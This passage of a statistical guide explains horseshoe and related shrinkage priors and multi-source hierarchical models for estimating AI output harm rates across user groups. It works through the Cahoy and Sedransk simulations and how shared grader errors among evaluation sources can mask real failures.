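Here m is the log-odds of the common rate, about −5.3 for 0.5%, and u has the horseshoe prior. Direct estimates of zero can't be converted to log-odds, because the result would be minus infinity. *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021) describes an intermediate "unmatched" model, which leaves the direct estimates as rates and uses log-odds only in the equation for the true rates. This avoids the problem with zeros, but the model still needs a variance for every group.

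The next table gives pooled estimates for a group with 80 outputs. The first horseshoe acts on rates, with normal errors and a τ of 0.05 percentage points. The second acts on log-odds, with a Poisson approximation to the counts and a τ of 0.1, which is equivalent to about 0.05 percentage points near a rate of 0.5%.

| Harmful outputs in 80 | Horseshoe, normal errors | Gamma(1, 200), counts | Horseshoe, counts |
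|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 24.9% | 7.5% | 24.4% |

For the group with three harmful outputs, modelling the counts lowers the horseshoe estimate from 3.1% to 1.2%, because the count model accounts for the fact that three harmful outputs often occur by chance. The prior does not explain the drop, since the log-odds version gives rates above 4% a higher prior probability (1.2%, compared with 0.4%). The group with 20 harmful outputs keeps almost all of its direct estimate.

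### When the data set no lower limit

The log-odds scale creates a new problem for groups with no harmful outputs. The probability of seeing none in n outputs is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which rises towards 1 as u falls. The data rule out high values of u but fit a log-odds of −20 or −2,000 almost equally well, so only the prior limits how low u can go.

When a group has no harmful outputs, a prior with Cauchy-like tails is too weak for the posterior mean of u to exist. Bhadra and Polson note that the horseshoe's density falls roughly as 1/u². The mean is the integral of u times the density, which falls only as 1/u, so the integral grows without bound. This happens even when the tail holds very little probability. With τ at 0.1 and no harmful outputs in 80, the posterior probability of a rate more than 100 times below the common one is only about 0.8%.

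Separation occurs when some combination of predictors perfectly divides the outcomes, apart from any ties on the boundary. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, call a predictor that does this by itself, with the boundary at zero, a "solitary separator". They prove that, under independent Cauchy priors, a coefficient's posterior mean does not exist if its predictor is a solitary separator. A group's indicator, which equals 1 for outputs from that group and 0 for all others, is a solitary separator whenever the group has no harmful outputs. In the invented case, this applies to about 134 of the 200 groups.

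Subtracting each predictor's average can make the posterior mean finite again, because changing one group's coefficient then also changes the predictions for every other group. But a finite mean may not be useful. In a simulation with separation but no solitary separator, Ghosh and colleagues still got unusually large coefficients under Cauchy priors, and one standard sampler explored the posterior extremely slowly. With a solitary separator, the running average of its coefficient was still diverging after a million draws under a Cauchy prior, but settled quickly under a normal prior or a Student-t prior with seven degrees of freedom.

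The harm rate always has a posterior mean because it lies between 0 and 1. An evaluator should therefore convert each draw of the log-odds to a rate before averaging. Averaging the log-odds first would give a number that depends on how long the sampler ran. Converting first does not help a sampler that gets stuck in the tail, so the prior also needs a limit.

### The regularised horseshoe

Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, add such a limit. In place of τ²λ², the variance of the group effect u is

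c²τ²λ²/(c² + τ²λ²)

When τλ is much smaller than c, the variance is close to τ²λ² and the prior behaves like the ordinary horseshoe. When τλ is much larger than c, the variance approaches c², so the largest effects have roughly a normal prior with standard deviation c. Groups with no harmful outputs then have finite means on the log-odds scale.

The limit also applies to severe failures. The table shows the most probable rate for two failing groups under the least shrinkage the prior allows, which occurs when λ is very large. The common rate is again 0.5%.

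| c, in log-odds | 20 harmful in 80 (25%) | 4 harmful in 8 (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 24% | 35% |
| 4 | 25% | 46% |

With c = 2, the prior shrinks the estimate only slightly for a group with 80 outputs but considerably for one with eight. With c = 0.5, the smaller group would look only mildly unusual even though half of its outputs were harmful. Values of c that seem large in other fields can be too small here, because rates of 0.5% and 50% differ by 5.3 in log-odds.

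Piironen and Vehtari tested the prior on 30 simulated observations with two useful predictors and 98 irrelevant ones. The ordinary horseshoe produced almost 200 divergent transitions, which are warnings that the sampler may have missed part of the posterior. The regularised version shortened the tails for the useful predictors and shrank the irrelevant ones just as well. But fixing c at 2 shrank the useful predictors too much. Piironen and Vehtari recommend giving c its own prior, for example one that turns the normal limit into a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 2. This shrinks extreme groups less while keeping the mean finite.

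In Piironen and Vehtari's tests on four cancer datasets, between 1% and 30% of the ordinary horseshoe's draws were divergent, while the regularised version had few or none under reasonable settings. The regularised version predicted slightly better than the ordinary horseshoe on one dataset, slightly worse on another and about the same on the other two. Piironen and Vehtari attribute the slightly worse result to a prior on c that was probably too restrictive. They suggest refitting with a looser prior to check for this, but would not trust the looser fit if it produced many divergent transitions. In a safety evaluation, a group whose estimate rises sharply under the looser prior deserves more testing.

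They also offer a way to choose τ. The sum of 1 − κ over all groups measures how many are effectively exempt from pooling. To make that number q out of N on average, τ should be about

τ₀ = q/(N − q) × 1/√(np(1 − p))

where p is the common rate and the second factor is an approximate standard error on the log-odds scale. For five exceptional groups out of 200, with 80 outputs each, τ₀ is 0.04. The τ of 0.1 used above corresponds to about 12 exceptional groups. The common default, a half-Cauchy prior with a median of 1, corresponds at its median to about 77. On one of the cancer datasets, the data barely changed this default prior on τ, so a supposedly neutral choice largely determined the result. Piironen and Vehtari recommend a half-Cauchy prior with scale τ₀ instead. Their formula relies on a normal approximation, so with counts this low it is only a starting point.

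### Heavy-tailed priors built for counts

Another approach avoids log-odds by adding a local scale to the gamma prior. Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2022), in *On Global-Local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data*, use the model

k ~ Poisson(E × R), R ~ Gamma(a, b/g)

E is the number of harmful outputs expected from the group's size and characteristics, R is the ratio of the group's true rate to its expected rate, and g is the group's local scale. A group with 80 outputs and an expected rate of 0.5% has an E of 0.4. If g is the same for all groups, the model is the ordinary gamma model. If each group has its own g, a large value weakens the shrinkage for that group alone.

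Hamura and colleagues prove how much pull remains for very large counts. Suppose the prior density of g falls as g to the power ξ. As k grows, the difference between the estimated expected count and k approaches 1 + ξ. The half-Cauchy tail of the horseshoe corresponds to a ξ of −1.5, so the estimate ends up half a count too low. An inverse-gamma prior with shape γ ends up γ counts too low. To remove the gap completely, they propose an "extremely heavy-tailed" prior with density

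γ/[(1 + g) × (1 + log(1 + g))^(1 + γ)]

The prior's tail falls only slightly faster than 1/g, just fast enough for the total probability to be finite. Losing half a count from 20 harmful outputs is trivial, so for safety work, getting that loss to exactly zero matters less than avoiding the gamma model's proportional shrinkage, which reduces a count of 20 to six.

The comparison of the priors used 200 simulated units and was repeated 1,000 times. In one setting, 5% of the units had about five times the ordinary rate, and half of the rest had exactly the ordinary rate. Datta and Dunson proposed the third prior below in 2016 for counts with many zeros. It has a half-Cauchy tail.

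| Method | Mean squared error, ordinary units | Mean squared error, exceptional units | 95% intervals containing the truth, exceptional units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.21 | 5.02 | 70% |
| Inverse-gamma local scale | 0.19 | 3.79 | 85% |
| Half-Cauchy tail | 0.43 | 2.90 | 94% |
| Extremely heavy tail | 0.26 | 3.03 | 91% |
| No pooling | 0.40 | 2.94 | – |

The extremely heavy-tailed prior was nearly as accurate as no pooling for the exceptional units, and it cut the error for ordinary ones by about a third. The half-Cauchy version was the most accurate for exceptional units but slightly worse than no pooling for ordinary ones. Hamura and colleagues explain that its strong shrinkage suits data with surplus zeros, which their simulation did not have. The invented safety case has no surplus either, because a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.4 already predicts zeros in two thirds of the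 groups. The gamma model did much better when 10% of the units were exceptional, with an error of 3.25 and coverage of 86%, because the extra exceptions widened its estimated prior.

These exceptional units were much easier to recognise than most failing user groups would be. Their average count was about 15, while a group with a 4% harm rate would average 3.2 harmful outputs in 80.

The real-data example covers violent crime in 2,855 towns in the Tokyo area in 2015. The model predicted each town's count from its area, population density by day and night, density of foreign residents, share of single-person households and average length of residence. Both the inverse-gamma and the extremely heavy-tailed priors identified several towns with far more crime than predicted. The gamma model gave these towns much lower estimates or missed them, and its intervals for the ten highest-risk towns were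 narrower. For ten randomly chosen towns with moderate risk, the three models hardly differed. The inverse-gamma and extremely heavy-tailed priors behaved as an evaluator would want with one failing group among hundreds, but the true crime risks are unknown, so the example can't show which estimates were right.

The model assumes Poisson variation, so clustered prompts can make a group look exceptional. Its local scale raises the prior mean as well as the prior variance, so g, unlike λ in the normal model, does not simply measure how far a group escapes pooling. For most safety evaluations, a binomial model with a regularised horseshoe on the log-odds is easier to interpret and runs in standard software such as Stan. The evaluator can check the binomial model's estimates for ordinary groups by hand with the conjugate formula.

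## Adding several evaluation sources to the model

The models described so far use one source. An evaluator with both an audit and a benchmark could add their counts, but the larger source would then dominate every group's estimate, even for groups where it is wrong. Cahoy and Sedransk published a model that avoids this problem (preprint 2024, journal version 2025). It allows each source's rate for a group to differ from the group's true rate by a separate amount, and it uses all the groups to estimate how large these differences usually are.

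Conflicting figures on health insurance prompted *Combining data from surveys and related sources* (Cahoy and Sedransk, 2023), which compared three estimates of the share of adults without insurance in Dixie County, Florida. The estimates were 25.4% from a US Census Bureau program, and 36.1% and 35.9% from two analyses of a telephone survey. A standard hierarchical model of the three figures gave 31.3%, with a 95% interval from 29.0% to 34.0% that contained none of them.

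Both telephone figures come from analyses of the same survey, so they support each other less than they seem to. In Orange County the two analyses gave 25.7% and 17.9%, so the choice of analysis alone can change an estimate by 7.8 percentage points. Two benchmarks that share prompts or a grader would also have related errors, which the model below would wrongly treat as independent.

The 2023 method considered every way of sorting the sources into clusters whose results agree. There are five ways to sort three sources, but 203 ways to sort the six results from three sources in two counties. The number soon becomes unmanageable, so Cahoy and Sedransk used global-local priors for a whole state.

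### Three levels of variation

For group i and source j, the model has three equations:

yᵢⱼ = θᵢⱼ + sampling error, with variance Vᵢⱼ

θᵢⱼ = μᵢ + source deviation, with variance λᵢⱼ²τ₁²

μᵢ = m + group effect, with variance λᵢ²τ₂²

The sampling error, source deviation and group effect are all normal with mean zero. The direct estimate is yᵢⱼ, and θᵢⱼ is the rate the source would show after unlimited testing. The group's harm rate, which earlier sections called θ, is now μᵢ. The common rate m has a flat prior.

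If an audit samples conversations at random and grades them perfectly, its θᵢⱼ equals μᵢ. A benchmark's θᵢⱼ may differ from μᵢ because its prompts are worded differently from real requests, and more testing would not remove that difference. The global scale τ₁ describes how far sources usually deviate, and τ₂ describes how far groups usually differ. The local scale λᵢⱼ allows one source to deviate further for one group, while λᵢ allows the group itself to be unusual.

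With a single source, the evaluator cannot separate a source deviation from a group effect, because the results depend only on the sum of the two variances. The evaluator therefore needs at least two sources that measure the same rate for a good share of the groups. The model by Nishina and colleagues also has several results per area, but each is a different outcome, so they do not measure a common rate.

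### How much weight each source gets

The variances of independent terms add, so yᵢⱼ varies around μᵢ with variance Vᵢⱼ + λᵢⱼ²τ₁². Multiplying the densities of a group's results by the prior for μᵢ gives a posterior proportional to

exp[−Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ − μᵢ)²/2 − (μᵢ − m)²/(2λᵢ²τ₂²)]

where wᵢⱼ = 1/(Vᵢⱼ + λᵢⱼ²τ₁²) is the weight of source j. For given scales, the sources combine into one figure:

ȳᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼyᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

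This figure has variance Sᵢ = 1/Σⱼ wᵢⱼ. Pooling then works as it does with one source, with Sᵢ in place of V:

pooled estimate = m + (1 − κᵢ) × (ȳᵢ − m), where κᵢ = Sᵢ/(Sᵢ + λᵢ²τ₂²)

The model estimates m as an average of the ȳᵢ with weights 1/(Sᵢ + λᵢ²τ₂²), so an exceptional group has little influence on the common rate.

No source's weight can exceed 1/(λᵢⱼ²τ₁²), however many outputs it contains. If τ₁ is 0.5 percentage points and the local scales are 1, an audit of a million outputs gets only about twice the weight of a source with a standard error of 0.5 points. If τ₁ were zero, the weights would be 1/V and the audit would dominate.

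A large λᵢ lowers κᵢ, which preserves the group's result, but a large λᵢⱼ lowers the weight of one source, which removes most of that source's result from the group's estimate. The horseshoe's heavy tail can therefore preserve evidence of a real failure at the group level or remove most of it at the source level.

Suppose a group's estimated harm rate is 1% in an audit and 4% in a benchmark, each with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The common rate is 0.5%, and τ₁ and τ₂ are both 0.5 percentage points.

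| Local scales | Benchmark's share of the weight | Combined figure (ȳ) | κ | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1, as in the standard model | 50% | 2.5% | 0.50 | 1.5% |
| Benchmark 6, others 1 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.65 | 0.7% |
| Group 6, others 1 | 50% | 2.5% | 0.03 | 2.4% |
| Benchmark and group 6, audit 1 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 1.1% |

The full model averages over all such combinations, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If two sources conflict, we cannot tell from them alone which is right.

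If both sources had shown 4%, one large group scale would explain both results, while explaining them by source effects would require two large source scales. The half-Cauchy prior gives a scale above 6 a probability of about 11%, and two such scales a joint probability of about 1%. Agreement between independent sources therefore makes a real failure the more likely explanation. The lasso prior gives a scale above 6 a probability of e⁻³⁶, so the model shrinks the result unless τ₂ is large.

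### Five versions of the model

Cahoy and Sedransk compared five versions:

| Version | Variance of the source deviation | Local scales |
|---|---|---|
| M1a | λᵢⱼ²τ₁² | Horseshoe prior |
| M1b | λᵢⱼ²τ₁² | Lasso prior |
| M11a | λᵢⱼ²λᵢ²τ₁² | Horseshoe prior |
| M11b | λᵢⱼ²λᵢ²τ₁² | Lasso prior |
| M12 | τ₁² | All fixed at 1 |

M12 is the standard hierarchical model. In the other four, both global scales have half-Cauchy priors, even when the local scales have lasso priors.

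The M11 versions, which adapt an idea from Smith and Griffin's 2023 model of consumer demand, assume that sources deviate more in exceptional groups. This can make failures harder to find, because a large λᵢ now increases the source variance along with the group variance. As λᵢ grows, κᵢ approaches τ₁²/(τ₁² + τ₂² × Σⱼ 1/λᵢⱼ²) instead of zero. With two sources, equal global scales and each λᵢⱼ at 1, that limit is one third, so even the most exceptional group is pulled a third of the way toward the common rate. The limit is lower when the sources agree closely, because the λᵢⱼ are then likely to be small.

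Anyone who writes this model as code should check the density of the squared scales. If λ has the half-Cauchy density 2/[π(1 + λ²)] and v = λ², then λ changes with v at the rate 1/(2√v). Multiplying the two gives

p(v) = 1/[π√v(1 + v)]

which is proportional to v^(−1/2)/(1 + v). *Geometric Ergodicity of Gibbs Algorithms for a Normal Model* (2025) gives the same form. Cahoy and Sedransk's formula has v² in both places where v belongs. That version cannot be a probability density, because its integral near zero is infinite. The misprint does not affect their sampler, which never uses the formula.

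### Drawing from the posterior

The sampler is a Gibbs sampler, which updates one unknown at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the data and the current values of the other unknowns. When a scale has a half-Cauchy prior, that distribution is not a standard one. Makalic and Schmidt (2015) solve this in *A simple sampler for the horseshoe estimator* by adding an auxiliary variable, a, for each scale. They use the inverse-gamma distribution, IG(shape, rate), whose density is proportional to x^(−shape−1) × exp(−rate/x). If a follows IG(1/2, 1) and λ² given a follows IG(1/2, 1/a), then λ is half-Cauchy.

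With I groups and J sources, one sweep of the sampler for M1a has six steps:

1. Draw each θᵢⱼ from a normal distribution. Its mean is the average of yᵢⱼ and μᵢ, weighted by 1/Vᵢⱼ and 1/(λᵢⱼ²τ₁²), and its variance is 1 divided by the sum of those weights.
2. Draw each μᵢ in the same way from the group's θᵢⱼ, with weights 1/(λᵢⱼ²τ₁²), and from m, with weight 1/(λᵢ²τ₂²).
3. Draw m from a normal distribution whose mean is the average of the μᵢ, weighted by 1/λᵢ², and whose variance is τ₂²/Σᵢ(1/λᵢ²).
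4. Draw each λᵢⱼ² from IG(1, 1/a + (θᵢⱼ − μᵢ)²/(2τ₁²)) and each λᵢ² from IG(1, 1/a + (μᵢ − m)²/(2τ₂²)).
5. Draw τ₁² from IG((IJ + 1)/2, 1/a + Σᵢⱼ(θᵢⱼ − μᵢ)²/(2λᵢⱼ²)) and τ₂² from IG((I + 1)/2, 1/a + Σᵢ(μᵢ − m)²/(2λᵢ²)).
6. Draw the auxiliary variable for each scale from IG(1, 1 + 1/scale²).

For M1b, step 4 draws the local scales from a generalised inverse Gaussian distribution, and they need no auxiliary variables.

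These steps correct several errors in the appendix to the journal article. The appendix gives no update for m and omits the sum in the update for τ₁². Its update for τ₂² uses θᵢⱼ − μᵢ instead of μᵢ − m, so an evaluator who copied it would estimate the spread between groups from the disagreements between sources.

### Checking convergence

For each simulated dataset, Cahoy and Sedransk ran 18,000 iterations and discarded the first 3,000 as burn-in. To test convergence, they ran five chains of 7,000 iterations and calculated split-R̂ for every county's μᵢ. This statistic compares the spread of all the draws combined to the spread within each half-chain. All 62 counties had values close to 1, which suggests that the chains agree.

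Ordinary split-R̂ can miss poor convergence in models with heavy tails. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, simulated four chains of 1,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution and moved one of them two units to the right. Split-R̂ stayed very close to 1. It also missed a chain with a third of the variance of the others.

The local scales of the horseshoe have this problem because Step 4 draws their squares from an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 1, which has an infinite mean. An evaluator should therefore monitor κᵢ and each source's share of the weight, which always lie between 0 and 1, as well as the harm rates. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, an R̂ below 1.01 computed from the ranks of the draws, and an effective sample size above 400. They also advise checking the tails separately before reporting the ends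 of an interval.

The sampler may be least reliable for exceptional groups, which are of greatest interest. Bhadra and Polson warn that it can move slowly when κ is near zero, where these groups belong. The problem was mild in their tests with one source, where 4,000 draws were equivalent to at least 400 independent draws. Bhadra and Polson suggest slice sampling, another way to draw the scales, if the chains move too slowly. That may not always help, as Makalic and Schmidt found slice sampling less efficient than the auxiliary variables on a diabetes dataset.

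### Uninsured adults in Florida

Cahoy and Sedransk applied the five versions to the 2010 insurance figures for 62 Florida counties. The figures came from the Census Bureau program, which combines a large survey with tax and Medicaid records, and from the telephone survey. The Census figures had much smaller standard errors, so in most counties the standard model's estimates were closer to them than to the telephone survey's figures. But the Census figures themselves come from a model that pools data, and Cahoy and Sedransk describe some of that model's assumptions as apparently untested, so the Census standard errors may be too small.

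The median 95% interval was 5.6 percentage points wide under the horseshoe version M1a and 6.4 points wide under the lasso version M1b. However, the horseshoe interval was substantially wider in eight counties, where either both sources were far from the rest of the state or they disagreed sharply with each other. A wider interval is appropriate there because there is less reason to trust the common rate or the sources.

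The two priors gave similar estimates for most counties. When one source was high and the other low, both priors gave an estimate in between. Their estimates differed most when both sources were high or both were low, because the lasso then moved the estimate much further towards the common rate. The standard model's estimates hardly differed between counties.

For an evaluator, this means the horseshoe is more likely to preserve a failure that two sources confirm, but it has no clear advantage when only one source finds it. Nobody can tell from the county data which estimates were more accurate, because the true rates are unknown.

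### Gains and losses in simulation

To test accuracy, Cahoy and Sedransk simulated data with known true rates. They kept the 62 counties, the two sources and the observed sampling variances, and set the common rate at 25%. They generated the group effects and the source deviations in two ways:

- Isolated exceptions: 10% to 40% of the effects were nonzero, and the rest were exactly zero.
- Widespread differences: most effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and 10% or 20% had a larger one.

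Combining these gave four cases with 122 settings in total and 100 datasets per setting. The table shows the median ratio of each version's error to the standard model's (M12). The error is the average distance from the true rate, as a fraction of the true rate.

| Case | Group effects | Source deviations | M1a | M11a | M1b | M11b | Settings where M1a beat M1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolated | Isolated | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 30 of 30 |
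| 2 | Widespread | Isolated | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 36 of 36 |
| 3 | Widespread | Widespread | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16 of 20 |
| 4 | Isolated | Widespread | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 17 of 36 |

M1a beat M1b in 99 of the 122 settings and was the best of the global-local versions in 90. Its advantage was larger when exceptions were rarer. In Case 1, when the exceptions had a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratio was 0.35 if 10% of effects were exceptions and 0.64 if 40% were.

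But M1a also did worse than the standard model in 14 settings, with error up to 35% larger. M1b did worse in only five settings, with error at most 10% larger.

Case 4 matters most for safety evaluation. Most user groups may share one low harm rate while a few fail, and an audit and a benchmark are likely to disagree slightly about nearly every group. The horseshoe lost to the lasso in more than half of these settings. The results in the preprint's supplement show that the outcome depended on the size of the group exceptions:

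| Standard deviation of group exceptions | M1a error relative to M12 | M1b error relative to M12 | Settings where M1a beat M1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.75 to 1.35 | 0.49 to 1.10 | 0 of 12 |
| 10 points | 0.71 to 1.06 | 0.62 to 1.01 | 5 of 12 |
| 20 points | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.76 to 0.90 | 12 of 12 |

The sources usually deviated by about 5 points. When the exceptional groups differed from the common rate by no more than that, the horseshoe probably treated ordinary disagreements between sources as exceptional groups. It won every time when the exceptions were about four times the usual deviation. So if an audit and a benchmark typically miss the true rate by half a percentage point, the horseshoe should be suited to finding harm rates several points above the common rate, but not rates of 1%.

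The largest gains deserve some caution because an exceptional county's true rate can be negative, and relative error then has no clear meaning. When the rate is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 20 points, it has about an 11% chance of being negative. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the highest in Case 3, the chance is 27%. The published method has no step for removing these counties.

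Evaluators should also be careful about using a single score to choose between M1a and M1b on their own data. Cahoy and Sedransk warn against using the deviance information criterion for models this complex. It is better to compare how well each version predicts held-out results.

### When one source is better than two

Adding a second source usually helped. In Cases 1 to 4, the median error of a horseshoe model was 1.8 to 2.7 times that of M1a when it used only the telephone survey, and 1.3 to 2.9 times when it used only the Census program.

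In Case 5, the telephone survey was noisy but nearly unbiased, while the Census figures were precise but wrong in 10% to 40% of counties. M1a had lower error than the telephone survey alone in all 18 settings, and the survey's median error was 66% larger than M1a's. The model could benefit from the Census figures where they were right without relying on them everywhere.

In Case 6, where the Census figures deviated from the true rate in every county, the telephone survey alone had a median error 15% below that of M1a. The result depended on the size of the deviations. When they had a standard deviation of 1 point, the telephone survey alone had more than twice the error of M1a. At 5 points its error was slightly lower than M1a's, and at 40 points it was 55% as large.

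If the evaluator knew how far each source usually deviates, adding a source would never increase the expected squared error, because the evaluator could give a poor source almost no weight. M1a has to estimate those deviations and uses the same τ₁ for both sources, so a source that is wrong everywhere also raises τ₁ for the good source.

Giving each source its own τ₁ would address this. The evaluator can estimate these scales separately even with two sources, because the covariance between the two sources' results across groups measures how much the true rates vary. The variation left in each source after subtracting this covariance and the sampling variance comes from that source's own deviations.

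The model also assumes that each source's deviations average zero. If a benchmark overstates harm by half a point in every group, the estimates will include part of that error. The evaluator could add an offset for each source and fix the audit's offset at zero. Cahoy and Sedransk tested neither change.

Combining surveys of the public brings similar gains and losses. Lahiri (2026), in *Combining information from multiple data sources using statistical modeling and methods*, combined an opt-in online survey with a random-sample survey of nearly 5,000 people. This did not consistently improve on the estimates from the random sample alone, but it did when the random sample was smaller. The opt-in surveys were especially inaccurate for adults under 30 and Hispanic adults, because some respondents answered "yes" to everything. λᵢⱼ allows for this kind of error, in which a source is wrong mainly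 about particular groups.

A second source can help even if it does not measure the outcome. Lahiri describes a model of support for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 US election. The model was fitted to a small poll and then applied to a larger Census survey that recorded voters' characteristics but not their choice of candidate. In Maryland, where Clinton won 60.3%, the poll alone gave 83.2% and the combined estimate was 67.9%. In Florida, the combined estimate was slightly less accurate than the poll alone. In a safety evaluation, unlabelled records of ordinary use could be used like the Census survey, to estimate how common each type of request is within each group.

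### Results with four sources

In a preliminary test, Cahoy and Sedransk also compared M1a using four sources with M1a using two. They used the 30 settings of Case 1 and drew sampling variances at random from those observed in Florida. The error with four sources was between 14% and 77% of the error with two.

With twice as many equally good sources, averaging alone would cut a typical error to about 71% of its original size and a squared error to 50%. The best results show much larger reductions, probably because several sources that agree can expose one that doesn't, which is impossible with two. But the gains shrank as the exceptions grew, even though larger exceptions should be easier to detect. Cahoy and Sedransk say that the question needs more study.

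Four benchmarks with the same grader are unlikely to produce gains like these. If the grader misses harm in Portuguese, all four will give rates that are too low, and the model's estimate will narrow around the wrong value.

### Applying the model to harm rates

The published tests use rates near 25%, where a normal distribution describes sampling error fairly well. At 0.5% this approximation can fail badly, because the model treats every V as known. Suppose a benchmark finds no harmful outputs in 80 and an audit finds three in 80. The usual formula gives the benchmark a V of zero and the audit a standard error of 2.1 points. With τ₁ at 0.5 points and local scales of 1, the benchmark gets 95% of the weight, and the combined figure is 0.19% even before any pooling between groups. Adding the counts would give 1.9%.

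A model of the counts would avoid this fault. The evaluator can take the earlier binomial model, with its group effects on the log-odds scale, and add a deviation for each source. Makalic and Schmidt show how to extend their sampler to binary outcomes by adding one more set of auxiliary variables. The source deviations would need the same limit on their tails as the group effects. The evaluator should test this version on simulated harm rates before using it, because the results from Florida do not show how it would behave.

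Cahoy and Sedransk treat V as known because one sample cannot confirm a model for the variances, and they suggest building such a model from earlier years' data. Evaluators could use tests of earlier versions of the same AI system in this way if the prompts and graders are comparable.

The published model also has no covariates, so it pulls every group towards the same rate. Adding a regression to the third equation would be simple, and Cahoy and Sedransk list it as future work.

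Their error measure is a poor guide to whether the model finds failing groups. It divides each error by the true rate and averages over groups. If a model estimates 0.5% for a group with a true rate of 4%, the relative error is 88%. If it estimates 1% for an ordinary group with a true rate of 0.5%, the relative error is 100%. A false alarm of half a percentage point therefore counts as a larger error than missing a severe failure.

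Bhadra and Polson measured the detection of exceptional areas using one source. They ranked simulated areas by 1 − κ, and an exceptional area ranked above an ordinary one 95% of the time. No equivalent figure exists for the several-source model, and Cahoy and Sedransk do not report how often its intervals contain the true rate. The shorter intervals in Florida could therefore reflect either better use of the data or overstated certainty.

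## Telling a faulty source from a real failure

When every source reports a high harm rate for a group, the several-source model can explain all the readings with one large group scale, and the group's estimate stays high. When only one source does, the most likely explanation under the model is a large local scale for that source, which removes most of its weight. This is the right result if the source is faulty, but if it has found a failure that the others missed, the model has discounted the only evidence of that failure. The model can measure how far a source lies from the others, but it can't determine whether the source is wrong. Cahoy and Sedransk call any reading that does not fit the standard hierarchical model "aberrant", and the term covers both cases.

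### A high reading against two low ones

Suppose three sources estimate a group's harm rate at 0.5%, 0.6% and 4%, each with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. With equal weights, the combined rate is 1.7%, which is over the developer's limit of 1%.

Now suppose the model gives the third source an extra variance of 9 squared percentage points, which is a local scale of 6 when τ₁ is 0.5 points. The source's total variance rises from 0.25 to 9.25, and its share of the weight falls from 33% to 1.3%. The combined rate is then 0.6%, with a 95% interval from −0.1% to 1.3%, which reverses the verdict without any new results.

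A much smaller adjustment, an extra standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the third source, would have been enough to bring the combined rate below 1%. The readings fit a far larger one better, because the third source lies 5.6 standard errors from the average of the other two. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, so at least one source is measuring something other than the group's harm rate.

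The third source's grader may flag harmless Portuguese replies. But the first two sources may instead share an error, such as a grader that misses most harmful replies in Portuguese, in which case the third source's rate of 4% is right. To model a shared error, we can move the extra variance of 9 from the third source to a single deviation shared by the first two, which makes the combined rate 3.9%.

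The two explanations fit the readings exactly equally well. If the evaluator starts with no preference between harm rates, the fit depends only on the differences between sources:

- The difference between the first two readings has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in both cases, because a shared deviation cancels out.
- The difference between their average and the third reading has a variance of 0.125 + 0.25 + 9 = 9.375 in both cases, because it does not matter on which side the 9 enters.

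The readings therefore have the same probability density under either explanation, so no computation on these three numbers can distinguish 0.6% from 3.9%, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

Because the published model has no shared deviation, it favors a faulty third source over a real failure. It needs one large scale to explain a faulty source but three to explain a real failure: one for the group and one for each of the two sources that missed it. Under the horseshoe, a scale has a prior probability of about 11% of exceeding 6, so a faulty source starts out about 73 times as probable as a real failure. If the evaluator counted the blind spot as one event instead of two, the ratio would be about 8.5. Assuming that the sources are independent therefore raises the odds against a real failure more than eightfold in this example.

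### What more sources can and cannot settle

With two equally precise sources, there isn't even a majority to go by. If they read 0.5% and 4%, an extra variance of 9 on the second gives an estimate of 0.6%, and the same extra variance on the first gives 3.9%. Both again fit the data equally well. Without other information, the posterior is symmetric around 2.25%, a rate that neither source supports. When τ₁ is small, the horseshoe gives the posterior a peak near each reading. The prior for the group then favours the lower reading only because it is closer to the common rate.

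Larger samples do not help, since they reduce only the sampling variance. Testing more groups helps a little because it shows how far apart the two sources usually are, but it cannot show which one is biased on average. Raising every group's true rate by one point and lowering both sources' offsets by one point leaves every reading unchanged, so the readings cannot show whether both sources are a point too low everywhere.

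*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several automatic ways of scoring the same 2,160 attempts by AI agents at tasks from a customer-service benchmark. The benchmark's own scoring and a language-model judge agreed on only 56% of attempts. The judge gave the same verdict 98% of the time when run twice, but that does not make its verdicts correct. It was impossible to tell from the disagreement alone which verdicts were wrong.

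A third source can settle a disagreement between two others only if its errors are independent of theirs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement within a panel of judges measures only the part of the error that differs between them. The shared part cancels out when their scores are compared, so detecting it requires an outside reference or further assumptions. A panel can therefore show little disagreement while sharing a large error.

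Adding sources can even make matters worse. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, prove that when K estimates share a fixed bias, a pool that treats them as independent converges on the truth plus the bias. As K grows, the pool's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so the probability that its interval contains the truth falls to zero. They also asked language models for the likely effects in a regression. The errors in the answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one.

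### Shared errors among language-model graders

Most evaluation sources use a language model as grader, so the independence of the sources depends largely on the graders. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers make the same error:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If two graders each miss 10% of harmful outputs, they both miss 1% when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.6 they both miss 6.4%.

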